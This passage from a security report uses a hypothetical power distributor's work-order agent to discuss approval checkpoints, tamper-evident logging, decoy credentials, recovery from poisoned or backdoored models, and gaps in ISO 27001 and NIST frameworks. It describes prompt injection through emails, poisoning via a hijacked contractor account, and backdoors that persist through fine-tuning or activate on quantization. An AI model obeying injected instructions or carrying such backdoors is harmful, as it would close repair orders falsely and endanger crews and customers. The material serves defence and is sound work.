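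People soon stop reviewing approval requests carefully, though. If the agent makes ten tool calls for each of its 600 daily emails, asking about every call would produce 6,000 requests a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to review at ten seconds each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files.

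Asking for human approval less often helps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that request one decision on a whole plan, or ask only when an agent tries to leave a restricted environment. Approving a whole plan makes more sense with CaMeL than with an ordinary agent, because text that arrives later can't add steps to the plan. If the distributor asks only about closures, and there are 100 a day at two minutes each, approval takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day.

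The supervisor also needs information beyond the request, because a request to close order 4417 looks the same whether or not a crew has repaired the line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it, and cites research in which the action a user approved differed from the one the system carried out. The approval screen should therefore show the crew's record, taken directly from the work-order system, not the agent's description. The checkpoint should carry out exactly the action the supervisor saw.

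Approval would be slowest at the distributor's busiest times, since a storm with 1,000 closures in a day would need 33 hours of a supervisor's time. The distributor could instead make closures reversible by keeping each order on the crews' list until someone on site confirms the repair. It could also stop the agent from closing orders and let crews close their own, which would probably cost less than any of the designs above.

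### When the policy engine fails

All these designs depend on a checkpoint that decides what the agent may do, which makes the checkpoint part of the trusted base. Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents a standard that computer security has had for such components since 1972. It requires that every action pass through the checkpoint, that nobody can tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to verify.

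A short list of fixed rules could meet that standard. Google's reasoning engine could hardly meet it, because it is a large AI system that draws on personnel records, project data and activity logs. Those logs include agents' inputs, so a hostile email might reach the engine through them. The risk is limited as long as the engine can only add restrictions to the fixed rules. But Valente and Zalewski also expect it to drop some challenges in situations it considers low-risk, so an attacker who fooled it would avoid a check.

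Labels can also be wrong or missing when data enters the system. If a dispatcher pastes an outside email into a request, CaMeL treats the pasted text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled values as trusted. The distributor should treat them as untrusted, even though this will block some legitimate work.

The checkpoint can also stop working. At 99.9 per cent availability it would be down for almost nine hours a year, quite possibly during a storm that also damages power and network connections. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to people, which would mean handling work orders by hand until the checkpoint worked again. Managers will be tempted to let the agent run unchecked instead. The distributor should decide in advance who may authorise unchecked operation and require two people to agree, because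 an attacker could cause the outage to get the checks switched off.

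## How is a compromise noticed, and how is a trustworthy system restored?

Limits on the agent's access give the example distributor time, but someone still has to notice the intruder and undo the damage. Both tasks depend on records the distributor made before it suspected anything.

### What to record

An investigator who learns that a contractor account was hijacked has to trace the account's reports into the training data, then to the models trained on them, and then to the work orders those models closed. This requires five kinds of records with shared identifiers.

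| Record | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions | A hash of each weekly snapshot and the account behind every report | Which reports came from the hijacked account? |
| Training runs | Starting weights, data snapshot, code, package versions and machine | Which runs used those reports? |
| Model versions | A hash of the weights, test results and dates in service | Which model was running on 3 June? |
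| Tool calls | Time, session, model version, input, parameters and result | Which email led to this closure? |
| Credential use | Account, machine and resource, including renewals and refusals | Where else did the thief go? |

For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the reasoning behind each decision, including rejected plans, to what should be logged. A compromised model can write a harmless-sounding explanation for a harmful act, so investigators should give more weight to its tool calls than to its explanations. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan, the credential that authorized it and the policy version that allowed it. With such entries, the distributor could list every closure that a faulty rule allowed.

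The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, co-written with agencies from eight other countries, warns that default log retention periods are often too short and that many systems overwrite old entries when storage runs out. An incident can take up to 18 months to discover. If the distributor's agent makes 6,000 tool calls a day and each log entry takes 50 kilobytes, 18 months of entries take up about 164 gigabytes, slightly more than one copy of the model.

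### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An intruder who controls the agent will want to erase the evidence. The Five Eyes agencies therefore advise giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. Administrators need similar limits, because an intruder may have stolen an administrator's password. The distributor could send its logs to a separate account run by a different team, on storage that blocks changes until a set date.

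*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a further protection, the hash chain. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks the match with the next. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change, so the latest hash must also be recorded somewhere the intruder can't alter, such as a public register. If the distributor records the hash there every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

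A protected log can still be false or incomplete, because an intruder on the agent's machine can send it invented events or stop sending any. The file store and the work-order system should therefore keep their own records of what the agent did. Detailed logs are also worth stealing, since they may hold customers' data and credentials, so the distributor should encrypt those fields and restrict who can read them.

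### Decoys

Besides fake copies of a model's weights, decoys (also called honeytokens) can be fake user accounts, files, database records or credentials, the four kinds listed in *PHANTOM* (2026).

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on attacking AI agents in a small laboratory system. The agent's goal was to export protected records from a web service, which leaked its real key on a debugging page. Ghifiardi first placed the decoys elsewhere in the service, and a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, took the real key and obtained the records after six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a decoy and ran 60 sessions with a 4-billion-parameter model.

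| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Holds a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all the measurable prevention, and the decoy helped detect attacks. The attackers were small models that had the route to the records in advance, so a more capable model might behave differently. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skipped machines that looked like decoys.

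The usual assumption that only intruders touch a decoy is also less reliable for AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, chose it over that key and lost its access. The distributor's agent might do the same, so a triggered decoy should suspend the account briefly and alert a person. Ghifiardi's system blocked the client for 15 minutes.

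The best place for a decoy password is the configuration file where an intruder would look for the real one. Decoys can also go in the text the model reads. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) does this and keeps the real credentials in a separate store for the tool software. If a decoy turns up in the agent's answer, the agent is leaking. The method doesn't cover credentials that an agent passes inside a tool call, which is a common way for agents to use them.

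A decoy credential won't catch an attacker who needs only the agent's normal permissions. A fake work order for a substation that doesn't exist would expose an agent that closes orders indiscriminately, but it would miss a backdoor tied to one real substation.

### Fixed tests and unusual access

After every weekly update, the distributor can run the new model on the same set of work orders and compare its decisions with the correct ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers these tests especially important for models that organisations keep fine-tuning. It adds that the comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data, so the test cases and their answers belong outside the training pipeline.

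A planned test set can find some backdoors that random work orders would miss. With five unfinished orders for each of the 400 substations, the distributor has 2,000 tests, and a model that wrongly closes all five orders from one substation stands out. The set would still miss a backdoor that needs two triggers. The distributor should also compare each new version with a trusted old one, not only with last week's. If wrong closures rise by 0.3 percentage points a week, no single update looks alarming, but after ten updates the rate is 3 points higher.

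Monitoring software can also learn an agent's usual pattern of tool calls and file access and flag departures from it. The distributor's agent reads about 3,000 files a day, so a thief who read 100 a minute would be obvious. One who read an extra 300 a day might pass for ordinary variation and would have 27,000 files after 90 days. If an intruder was already active while the software was learning, the baseline includes their behaviour. Storms cause false alarms, because a legitimate rush of work looks abnormal.

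Crews may provide the most reliable signal of false closures. A crew that finds a line still damaged after its repair order was closed has evidence that no intruder on the network can delete. The crew's report should go to the security team as well as the repair desk.

### The order of recovery

Researchers have written far more about stopping attacks on agents than about recovering from them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a literature review, counted 452 safeguards, of which 2 concerned recovery. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that existing incident-response models don't fit the particular risks of frontier AI.

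*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* has one of the more detailed procedures, written for a hidden implant that activates across many agents. Adapted to the distributor, recovery runs as follows:

1. **Contain.** Cut the agent's outside connections, stop automatic forwarding, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines. This works even if nobody yet knows what the trigger is or where the implant sits.
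2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the agent's keys together with the longer-lived ones that can renew them. Do it all at once, since an intruder who loses one key may start using the others.
3. **Trace.** Secure the logs and hash every component, then list each model and search index that came from the suspect part.
4. **Choose a known-good state.** Look for the latest saved version that predates the earliest sign of trouble, and check what that date rests on.
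5. **Rebuild.** Use clean machines and new credentials.
6. **Test.** Run the fixed behavioural tests, and check that the permission rules still block what they should.
7. **Reconnect gradually.** Let the agent search files first, then read mail, and close work orders last.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating a compromised model and recording its descendants before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. A complete rollback also requires a complete list of descendants. If the distributor replaces the work-order model but forgets a smaller one trained on its answers, the corrupted smaller model stays in service.

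The list has to cover more than weights, because a hostile instruction may be in the agent's memory, its startup prompt, a tool description or the file store's search index, where a new model would still read it. Conversely, malicious code in a software package doesn't prove that the model learned a backdoor.

If the distributor kept records of its training runs, it can look up the descendants of its own models. To find descendants of a supplier's model, it may have to rely on statistical tests. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares models' answers to decide whether one derived from another. Across more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the derivations the test reported were real, and it missed 10 to 20 per cent of those that existed. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge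 Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) says that earlier methods have not yet produced unambiguous evidence of descent, which matters if a supplier disputes the result.

An attacker may also target the backups, so *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends that ordinary agents have no access to the accounts that manage backups, that no agent be able to make saved copies expire in bulk, and that at least one copy be kept offline or under separate administration.

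### Four ways to get a working model back

Rollback means returning to a saved version. If that version predates the compromise, its weights don't contain the attacker's changes, and defenders can know this without understanding the attack. But old weights may not work with current software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving a recovery package that includes the settings, the tool versions and whatever is needed to make the agent's memory readable again.

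Retraining from trusted weights keeps more of the recent data, but any untraced poison reintroduces the trigger. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) contrasts this with removing someone's private data, where retraining is the gold standard because the organisation knows which records to leave out.

Targeted removal, often called machine unlearning, tries to erase the learned behaviour without full retraining. It would be the cheapest option if it worked reliably. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour, even when given every poisoned example, which a real defender could not expect to have. The failures occurred across several kinds of attack and model. In tests on image classifiers, *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of poisoning.

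Some results are more hopeful. *DUP* (2025) combines a detector of poisoned examples with unlearning, and claims, based on its developers' own evaluation, to remove backdoors from language models even when attackers adapt to it. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that further fine-tuning on harmless data removed its backdoors, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors could survive later safety training. The newer paper suggests two reasons for the difference. Its backdoor was unlike the harmless data, and it counted an attack as successful only under a stricter measure, so a backdoor that was only weakened could be counted as removed.

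A backdoor that closes work orders would closely resemble the distributor's ordinary training data, so the 2024 result is the more relevant warning. The distributor shouldn't expect its weekly fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

The last option is to switch to another model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that fine-tuned models inherit their parent's vulnerabilities, and that malicious prompts written for the parent work better on its descendants than prompts written for unrelated models. The replacement should therefore come from a different lineage, ideally from a different developer.

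| Method | When to trust it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The saved version predates the compromise | The estimated date may be wrong |
| Retraining | Both the starting weights and the data are clean | Unidentified poison returns |
| Targeted removal | Not on its own, on present evidence | The backdoor may survive unnoticed |
| Another model | It has a separate origin and no suspect data | It doesn't know the distributor's work, and may have flaws of its own |

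Rollback and retraining are most trustworthy when the distributor can establish when the compromise happened and trace the data. If the flaw was in the model it originally downloaded, every snapshot contains the flaw, and the only remedy is to switch to a different model.

### Ten suspect versions

Suppose the distributor discovers that a stranger has been using a contractor's account, and that the first false reports entered training ten weekly updates ago. All ten versions since then are suspect, and the last clean snapshot is eleven weeks old. If the distributor keeps snapshots for only eight weeks, it deleted the clean one three weeks ago.

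Snapshots must therefore outlast the longest plausible delay in detection:

retention period ≥ longest detection delay + one update interval + time to investigate.

With a delay of 18 months, that comes to more than 80 weekly snapshots. Eighty full models take up 11.2 terabytes, but 80 copies of the reports need only 6.4 gigabytes, and 80 sets of add-on weights need about 32 gigabytes. The distributor can therefore keep all the data and add-on weights, but only one of the older full models per month. A rollback may then go up to a month further back than necessary. Automatic deletion should stop as soon as anyone raises an alarm.

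The eleven-week-old model is the quickest to restore, provided the intrusion began ten weeks ago as estimated. If investigators find an earlier suspicious login, the distributor has to restore an older version. Meanwhile, the distributor can train a more current model from the original download, using the old data snapshot plus newer reports that match a crew's timesheet. This keeps most of the legitimate work done since the intrusion. In his SC Media column, Travis Rosiek calls this "precise recovery". He also wants a deadline for restoring identity systems, which makes sense because nobody can safely reconnect an agent while the login directory may still be compromised.

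Restoring the model doesn't correct the work orders. At 100 closures a day, the suspect versions closed about 7,000 in ten weeks. An ordinary program can compare these with the records from the crews' own devices and reopen any without a match. If 2 per cent have no match, crews will have 140 sites to visit, starting with lines where a fault could injure someone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends identifying actions that can't be undone before giving an agent permission to take them.

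### Working by hand in the meantime

The repair may take days, and faults on the lines will need attention before it is finished. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and partners in several countries, tells operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual work. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

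Handling 600 emails a day at three minutes each takes 30 hours, or four people working full shifts. The distributor needs to know who those four people are and give them access to the work-order system that doesn't go through the agent. Working one day a month without the agent would keep them in practice and show whether three minutes is realistic. A storm would require more people, perhaps on loan from neighbouring companies.

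### Exercises and restoration drills

An assume-compromise exercise gives testers a foothold at the start, whereas an ordinary security test checks whether they can get in. The exercise measures how far the testers get, how soon someone notices and whether the staff can recover. *AI Security Priorities* calls for exercises on AI-specific events such as model theft or a compromised training pipeline.

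The distributor could start the exercise by giving testers a contractor's login. The testers submit 20 false but harmless reports containing a made-up equipment code, and the exercise leaders tell nobody else. If no one has noticed after ten weeks, the leaders reveal which account was used. The security team must then find all 20 reports, name the ten model versions trained on them and say which work orders those versions closed. The leaders can score the result because they already know the answers. Models should be trained on the test reports only in a copy of the pipeline, to keep the reports out of the working model.

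*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tests an agent's permission boundary as though the model were already hostile, by sending harmful tool calls straight to the boundary.

A restoration drill starts with an empty machine, the saved copies and a time limit, say 48 hours. Copying 140 gigabytes takes under 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, so most of the time will go to problems such as a missing software version, a decryption key that only one absent employee holds, or a test set that nobody updated. The clock should stop only when the agent passes its tests and the crews can use it. At least one drill a year should use the offline copy, with the usual administrator accounts disabled.

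### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers try 300 attacks on the permission boundary and it blocks them all. If each attack had a chance *p* of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^300. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent.

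A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ghifiardi's figure for zero exports in 20 sessions is 16 per cent because the interval uses a different formula and allows for error in both directions.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and future attacks resemble them. Three hundred rewordings of one malicious email may provide little more evidence than a single trial. A real attacker also looks for kinds of attack that the testers left out, and the formula sets no limit on how often those succeed. Even at a true failure rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

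Restoration drills are too rare for this kind of statistics. Four successes in a year are compatible with a failure rate of 53 per cent, so the distributor should judge its drills by the faults they uncover and whether someone has fixed those faults before the next drill.

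## How much do general enterprise security frameworks already cover?

Most organisations that need to secure an AI system already run a security programme, often built on a published framework older than their first language model. Suppose the example distributor was certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, when it installed the work-order agent. Much of what the AI system needs would then be in place, and the distributor would want to know what was missing before paying for anything new.

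### Five frameworks for five purposes

The most widely used frameworks are different kinds of document, and a company may follow several at once.

| Framework | What it is | What an organisation does with it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | A management system | Assesses its risks, chooses controls and has an outside auditor certify the process |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 | A list of outcomes | Compares the outcomes it achieves now with the ones it wants |
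| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of controls | Selects safeguards, usually from a baseline for low, moderate or high impact |
| NIST SP 800-207, with CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model | An architecture, and a scale for measuring progress towards it | Checks each access request, and grades how far it has got |
| SOC 2 | An audit report | Has an accountant examine its controls, and shows customers the result |

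ISO/IEC 27001 mainly sets requirements for how a company manages security. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company must state which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others. It may add its own controls. It also chooses the scope of the certificate, so a certificate can cover the head office's computers but not the machines that train the model.

CSF 2.0 groups 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data. The organisation decides how often to do this and where to keep the backups. NIST (2024) states that the outcomes apply to AI systems as well as to other technology, and are not a checklist. SP 800-53 is much more specific. American federal agencies have to use it, and many other organisations borrow from it.

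CISA's maturity model grades an organisation from "traditional" to "optimal" in five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence indefinitely, so few will reach the top level in all five. In a later practice guide, NIST describes the purpose of zero trust architecture as secure authorised access to an organisation's resources, which does not include ensuring that people with authorised access use it properly.

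The distributor is more likely to read a SOC 2 report than to commission one, because its cloud provider probably has one. The report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) points out that SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI. The result therefore depends on how the auditor interprets the general criteria.

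### What the existing controls cover

A control covers a risk as written if an auditor could apply it to the AI component without changing its meaning. Encrypting a stored file, for example, works the same way for weights as for payroll records. Other controls help only after someone reinterprets a word such as "user" or "component" to include an agent or a model. In the table, "not covered" means the attack would still work even if the distributor carried out the closest control perfectly.

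No standards body has issued these verdicts, and a reasonable auditor might change one or two of them. Codes such as PR.AA-05 refer to CSF outcomes, and codes such as SC-28 refer to controls in SP 800-53.

| Component | What could go wrong | Verdict | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An intruder copies or changes stored reports | Covered as written | SC-28, protection of information at rest |
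| Training data | A valid account submits false reports | Not covered | SI-10, input validation |
| Training pipeline | Someone changes the training script or installs an unapproved package | Covered as written | PR.PS-01, configuration management; PR.PS-05, unauthorised software |
| Training pipeline | Nobody can trace a model to its data and starting weights | Covered after reinterpretation | SR-4, provenance, if a model counts as a system component |
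| Weights | A thief copies the file from a disk or a network | Covered as written | SC-28; SC-8, protection in transmission |
| Weights | A thief reads the weights from memory while the model runs | Covered as written | PR.DS-10, protection of data in use |
| Weights | A signed, unaltered model contains a backdoor | Not covered | ID.RA-09, authenticity and integrity of software |
| Retrieval stores | The agent shows someone a file that person may not open | Covered after reinterpretation | PR.AA-05, access permissions, if they follow the requester |
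| Retrieval stores | The model obeys instructions in a document | Not covered | SI-10 |
| Connectors and agent credentials | A key opens more than the job needs | Covered as written | AC-6, least privilege |
| Connectors and agent credentials | The agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose | Covered after reinterpretation | PR.AA-05, separation of duties, if the agent counts as one of the parties |
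| Model behaviour | The agent's decisions drift away from their usual pattern | Covered after reinterpretation | DE.CM-09, monitoring, if it includes decisions as well as machines |
| Model behaviour | The agent makes a plausible but wrong decision within its permissions | Not covered | None |

Even when a framework covers a protection, that protection may be hard to provide. PR.DS-10 clearly applies to weights in memory, but confidential computing on AI chips still has gaps, so a laboratory that adopts this outcome may have no way to achieve it fully.

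The rows that need reinterpretation are the easiest to get wrong. Suppose an auditor asks who may read the distributor's 1.2 million files. The agent's account may, with a manager's documented approval. The auditor would find a fault only by asking on whose behalf the agent is searching, and nothing in the wording of PR.AA-05 prompts that question.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, has tried to measure how much existing security controls need to be reinterpreted for AI. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) sets out its method for assessing systems that contain AI. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Navigating the AI Security Landscape*, the method identifies a hundred SP 800-53 controls that AI might affect and gives assessors extra questions to ask about them. SP 800-53 has several hundred controls even before optional enhancements, so most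 of the controls carry over unchanged.

The "not covered" verdicts are open to dispute, because the general frameworks arguably cover poisoned data and backdoors in broad terms. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess all its information security risks, and one CSF outcome is that the organisation identifies vulnerabilities in its assets. Poisoned data is one such risk, and a backdoor is one such vulnerability. This reading of the texts is correct, but it doesn't help the distributor much. Its security team won't include data poisoning in the risk assessment if they have never heard of it, and even if they do include it, they will find no control in the ISO annex that stops it.

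### How an attack gets past a working control

In the four uncovered rows, an attacker can cause harm without defeating the control. Each control verifies a fact about a file, a login or a request, but the harm depends on something it doesn't check.

Input validation (SI-10) checks that an input has permitted characters, a sensible length and values within range. "Line 12 repaired at 14:20" passes these checks even if no crew has been near line 12. In an ordinary database, the false report would be one bad record, but the distributor trains a model on it, so it can also affect decisions about other lines.

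Checks on authenticity and integrity are similarly limited, because they establish where a model came from, but nobody can then review its weights as they would review code. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes models built by researchers in which this rounding triggers hidden behaviour. If a distributor rounded such a model's weights from two bytes each to one, the original 140-gigabyte file could pass every test while the 70-gigabyte version misbehaved. Ordinary change management would catch this if the distributor treated the rounding as a change and repeated its tests, and if those tests happened to include the behaviour.

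SI-10 comes closer to addressing prompt injection than poisoning. In its discussion of the control, NIST warns that a program may interpret content as commands, and recommends screening inputs before they reach the interpreter. Such screening works against SQL injection but not against prompt injection in a language model. An optional enhancement restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It would protect the distributor's agent very well, but the agent could no longer read mail from the public.

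An agent that acts outside its task exceeds its authority. NSA's guidelines call for authenticating every "non-person entity" as well as every person. That category includes agents, so each one gets an identity and a key, but a valid login doesn't show that the agent has interpreted its task correctly.

ISACA's *Preparing Zero Trust for AI Disruption* uses the term "excessive agency", from the security group OWASP, for an AI system with too much functionality, permission and autonomy. General frameworks cover excess permission well and include controls for switching off unneeded functions. They have little on autonomy, because they were written for programs that follow their code and employees who answer to a manager. OWASP's remedy is to separate the agent's recommendation of an action from the execution of that action, and to require approval for sensitive actions. This extends an old accounting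 rule that the clerk who requests a payment may not also approve it. The table therefore counts misuse of a permitted tool as covered after reinterpretation. But if the approver knows only what the agent reports, a plausible wrong decision will still get through.

### Seven kinds of AI data

The most detailed comparison of ordinary controls with AI data is *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It divides that data into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (how a model's layers are arranged and connected), weights, and two kinds of software that carry data in and out, application programming interfaces and software development kits.

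Sherman then offers three starting points for choosing how to protect each component: the state of the data (stored, in transit or in use), the attacker and the supplier. For stored data, SC-28 provides encryption, offline storage and special hardware for the keys, which protect a university's medical images and a company's weights equally well. A small company that starts from the attacker, and expects a military hacker to steal its weights and put it out of business, might also add decoy copies and move old training data offline. It would be unlikely to take these steps if it only asked whether the file was encrypted. A buyer who starts from the supplier, and finds a set of test images on a university website, should find out whether the university made them or whether anyone can upload files there.

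In Sherman's analysis, many risks to AI data are risks to data in general, and existing controls can reduce them. Sherman finds at least two risks that these controls don't adequately address: training data poisoned before the company collected it, and backdoors in neural networks. An attacker can build a backdoor into a model's architecture, where filtering the training data wouldn't help. For both problems, Sherman directs organisations to newer research on filtering data and testing a model's behaviour.

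The division into seven helps the distributor because an asset register might list "AI model" as a single item, which would leave the test set of work orders with no owner and perhaps no access controls.

Sherman matched risks with controls on paper but didn't examine how well any organisation applied the controls. The study also leaves out agents, because their permissions and partial autonomy add complexity. Two of the four uncovered risks in the table, instructions in documents and wrong decisions by an authorised agent, are therefore largely outside its scope. The finding that ordinary protections cover much of the risk is better supported for stored data and weights than for the integration layer, where a mistake by the distributor's agent would reach the repair crews.

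### Ordinary security for new assets?

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Sherman warns against "AI exceptionalism", which means treating AI as separate from the cloud services and networks it runs on. This leads people to look for novel protections and overlook encryption and access controls, which many organisations still haven't applied properly. NIST's discussion draft of AI-specific controls (2026) also builds on general security controls, and assumes that an organisation has already implemented the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems.

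Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories argue that traditional security assessments often miss the risks specific to AI, mainly because attackers of AI systems have different goals. An intruder on an ordinary network typically tries to gain administrator rights, move to other machines and steal data. Someone attacking an AI system may only want to slow it down, overwhelm its operators with false alarms or make its answers less accurate.

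The distributor could run into this problem. Suppose it gives hired testers a contractor's login. They can't open the payroll, gain administrator rights or reach another server, so they report that the account is well contained. But an attacker could poison the model using only the account's ordinary right to submit reports. The testers would have found this only if someone had asked them to try to change what the agent does.

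Yet most of the attacks that Smith and Ingram describe in detail are ordinary software attacks. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test builds. The installation tool gave priority to the public copy, which then collected usernames, settings and files from developers' machines. The makers of Keras, a machine-learning library, had blocked code hidden in model files, but the library still loaded files in an older format without that protection, so an attacker could get round the block by using the older format. Both kinds of attack could also affect software unrelated to AI, such as accounting software. The accompanying advice is also ordinary: to verify signatures, use reputable sources and test a model in isolation before connecting it to anything.

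Smith and Ingram also write that, for an attacker who has access, conventional attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. This view is closer to Sherman's than their criticism of traditional assessments suggests. The real incidents of 2025 and 2026 support it, since the intruders at LiteLLM, Drift and Hugging Face all used stolen credentials or weaknesses in ordinary software.

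The two sides are partly warning different people. Sherman worries about policymakers who treat everything about AI as new, while Smith and Ingram worry about assessors who assume nothing about it is new. Neither paper measures how many AI risks a competent ordinary assessment misses, so the size of the gap is a matter of judgement.

Still, the table suggests that the gap is in protecting integrity, since all four uncovered risks begin with a loss of it: a false report, a corrupted model, a planted instruction or a wrong decision. The frameworks cover theft and outages much better. "Ordinary security applied to new assets" is therefore a fair description of keeping weights secret or restoring a failed server, but not of making sure that the agent closes the right work orders.

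### What an auditor sees

Even a suitable control is of little use unless someone checks that it works on the AI system. Bandara and colleagues argue that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits assume that the system is stable and that the company has declared it. Staff typically spend more than a hundred hours per audit collecting screenshots and settings, which may be out of date by the time the auditor reads them. Software that gathers this evidence automatically has reduced the work, but it reads the settings of known services and can't assess how a model behaves.

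They also describe "shadow AI", AI systems that employees set up without telling the security team. An engineer can connect a program to a commercial model with a single request and a personal key. If a planner at the distributor did this to summarise outage reports, the system would not appear in any inventory and no auditor would ask about it. They propose finding unregistered systems by searching the monitoring data that AI tools already produce, but this would miss any tool that sends no such data.

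Bandara and colleagues are promoting their own replacement for these audits, and they overstate the case when they say ISO 27001 was designed for static web applications. It also applies to paper files and locked doors. A SOC 2 report can also cover several months of operation instead of a single day. The criticism is more convincing for a model that changes every week. If an auditor examined five of the distributor's 52 yearly versions at random, the chance of picking a single tampered version would be about 10 per cent (5 in 52). With ten tampered versions, the chance of picking at least one would be about 67 per cent. Even after picking a tampered version, the auditor would look for a signed approval and a test result, and a backdoored version could have both.

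### What the distributor's ISO 27001 programme would catch

Suppose the distributor's programme is good, and its scope and asset register include the AI system. Regular access reviews would then show that the agent could open personnel files although its work concerns faults. Authentication rules would lead the distributor to require a second factor for contractors, which stops a thief who has only a password. Change management would prevent one person from rewriting the training script alone. Controls on installing software would probably have kept the fake OpenAI repository off an employee's machine. Supplier management would produce a list of every connector that holds the company's credentials, with a contact for each in case of a breach.

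All of this would come from controls that the distributor already maintains for its billing system. The distributor would also have logs, backups and a plan for working without the agent. The backups might not go back far enough, because companies usually set retention periods to recover from failed disks and ransomware, not from a hijacking that lasts from March to September. One CSF outcome is that staff verify a backup's integrity before restoring it, but a backup made in July could be intact and still contain the false reports.

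Three risks would pass through the programme even if everyone did their job:

- **False reports from a valid account.** A thief with a contractor's laptop may have the second factor too. The reports arrive in the right format, and the weekly fine-tuning is a routine change that the distributor sensibly approved once, since nobody wants a meeting about it every week.
- **A backdoor in the downloaded model.** The developer is reputable, the signature is valid and the questionnaire that the distributor sends to suppliers comes back complete. The developer may not know about the backdoor either.
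- **An email that gets the agent to close a work order.** The agent has permission to close orders, and the log records the closure accurately. Staff would find the entry if they looked, but they would have no reason to look until a crew or a customer complained.

The distributor can deal with these three risks under the existing ISO/IEC 27001 by adding them to its register, naming an owner for each and adopting controls that the annex doesn't contain. The cap on reports per account would address the first risk, and the rule that no order closes without a crew's own record would address the other two. An auditor could test both measures in an afternoon by submitting too many reports from one account and trying to close an order that has no crew record.

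## Do AI-specific standards and laws fill the gaps?

The example distributor's ISO/IEC 27001 programme left three risks open: false reports from a valid account, a backdoor in the downloaded model, and an email that gets the agent to close a work order. Since 2023, standards bodies, security agencies and legislators have written many documents about AI security. Several name these risks, but that alone doesn't require anyone to address them. The distributor needs to know what each document requires, who it applies to, and whether anyone checks compliance.

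### Threat lists, guidance, requirements and certificates

The best-known threat list for AI is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use, with case studies and suggested countermeasures. It would help testers decide what to try on the distributor's agent, but it sets no requirements for companies to comply with.

Guidance recommends measures and leaves the choice to the reader. Auditable requirements are specific enough for an outsider to check whether a company has met them. Certification means an independent auditor has confirmed that the company meets the requirements.

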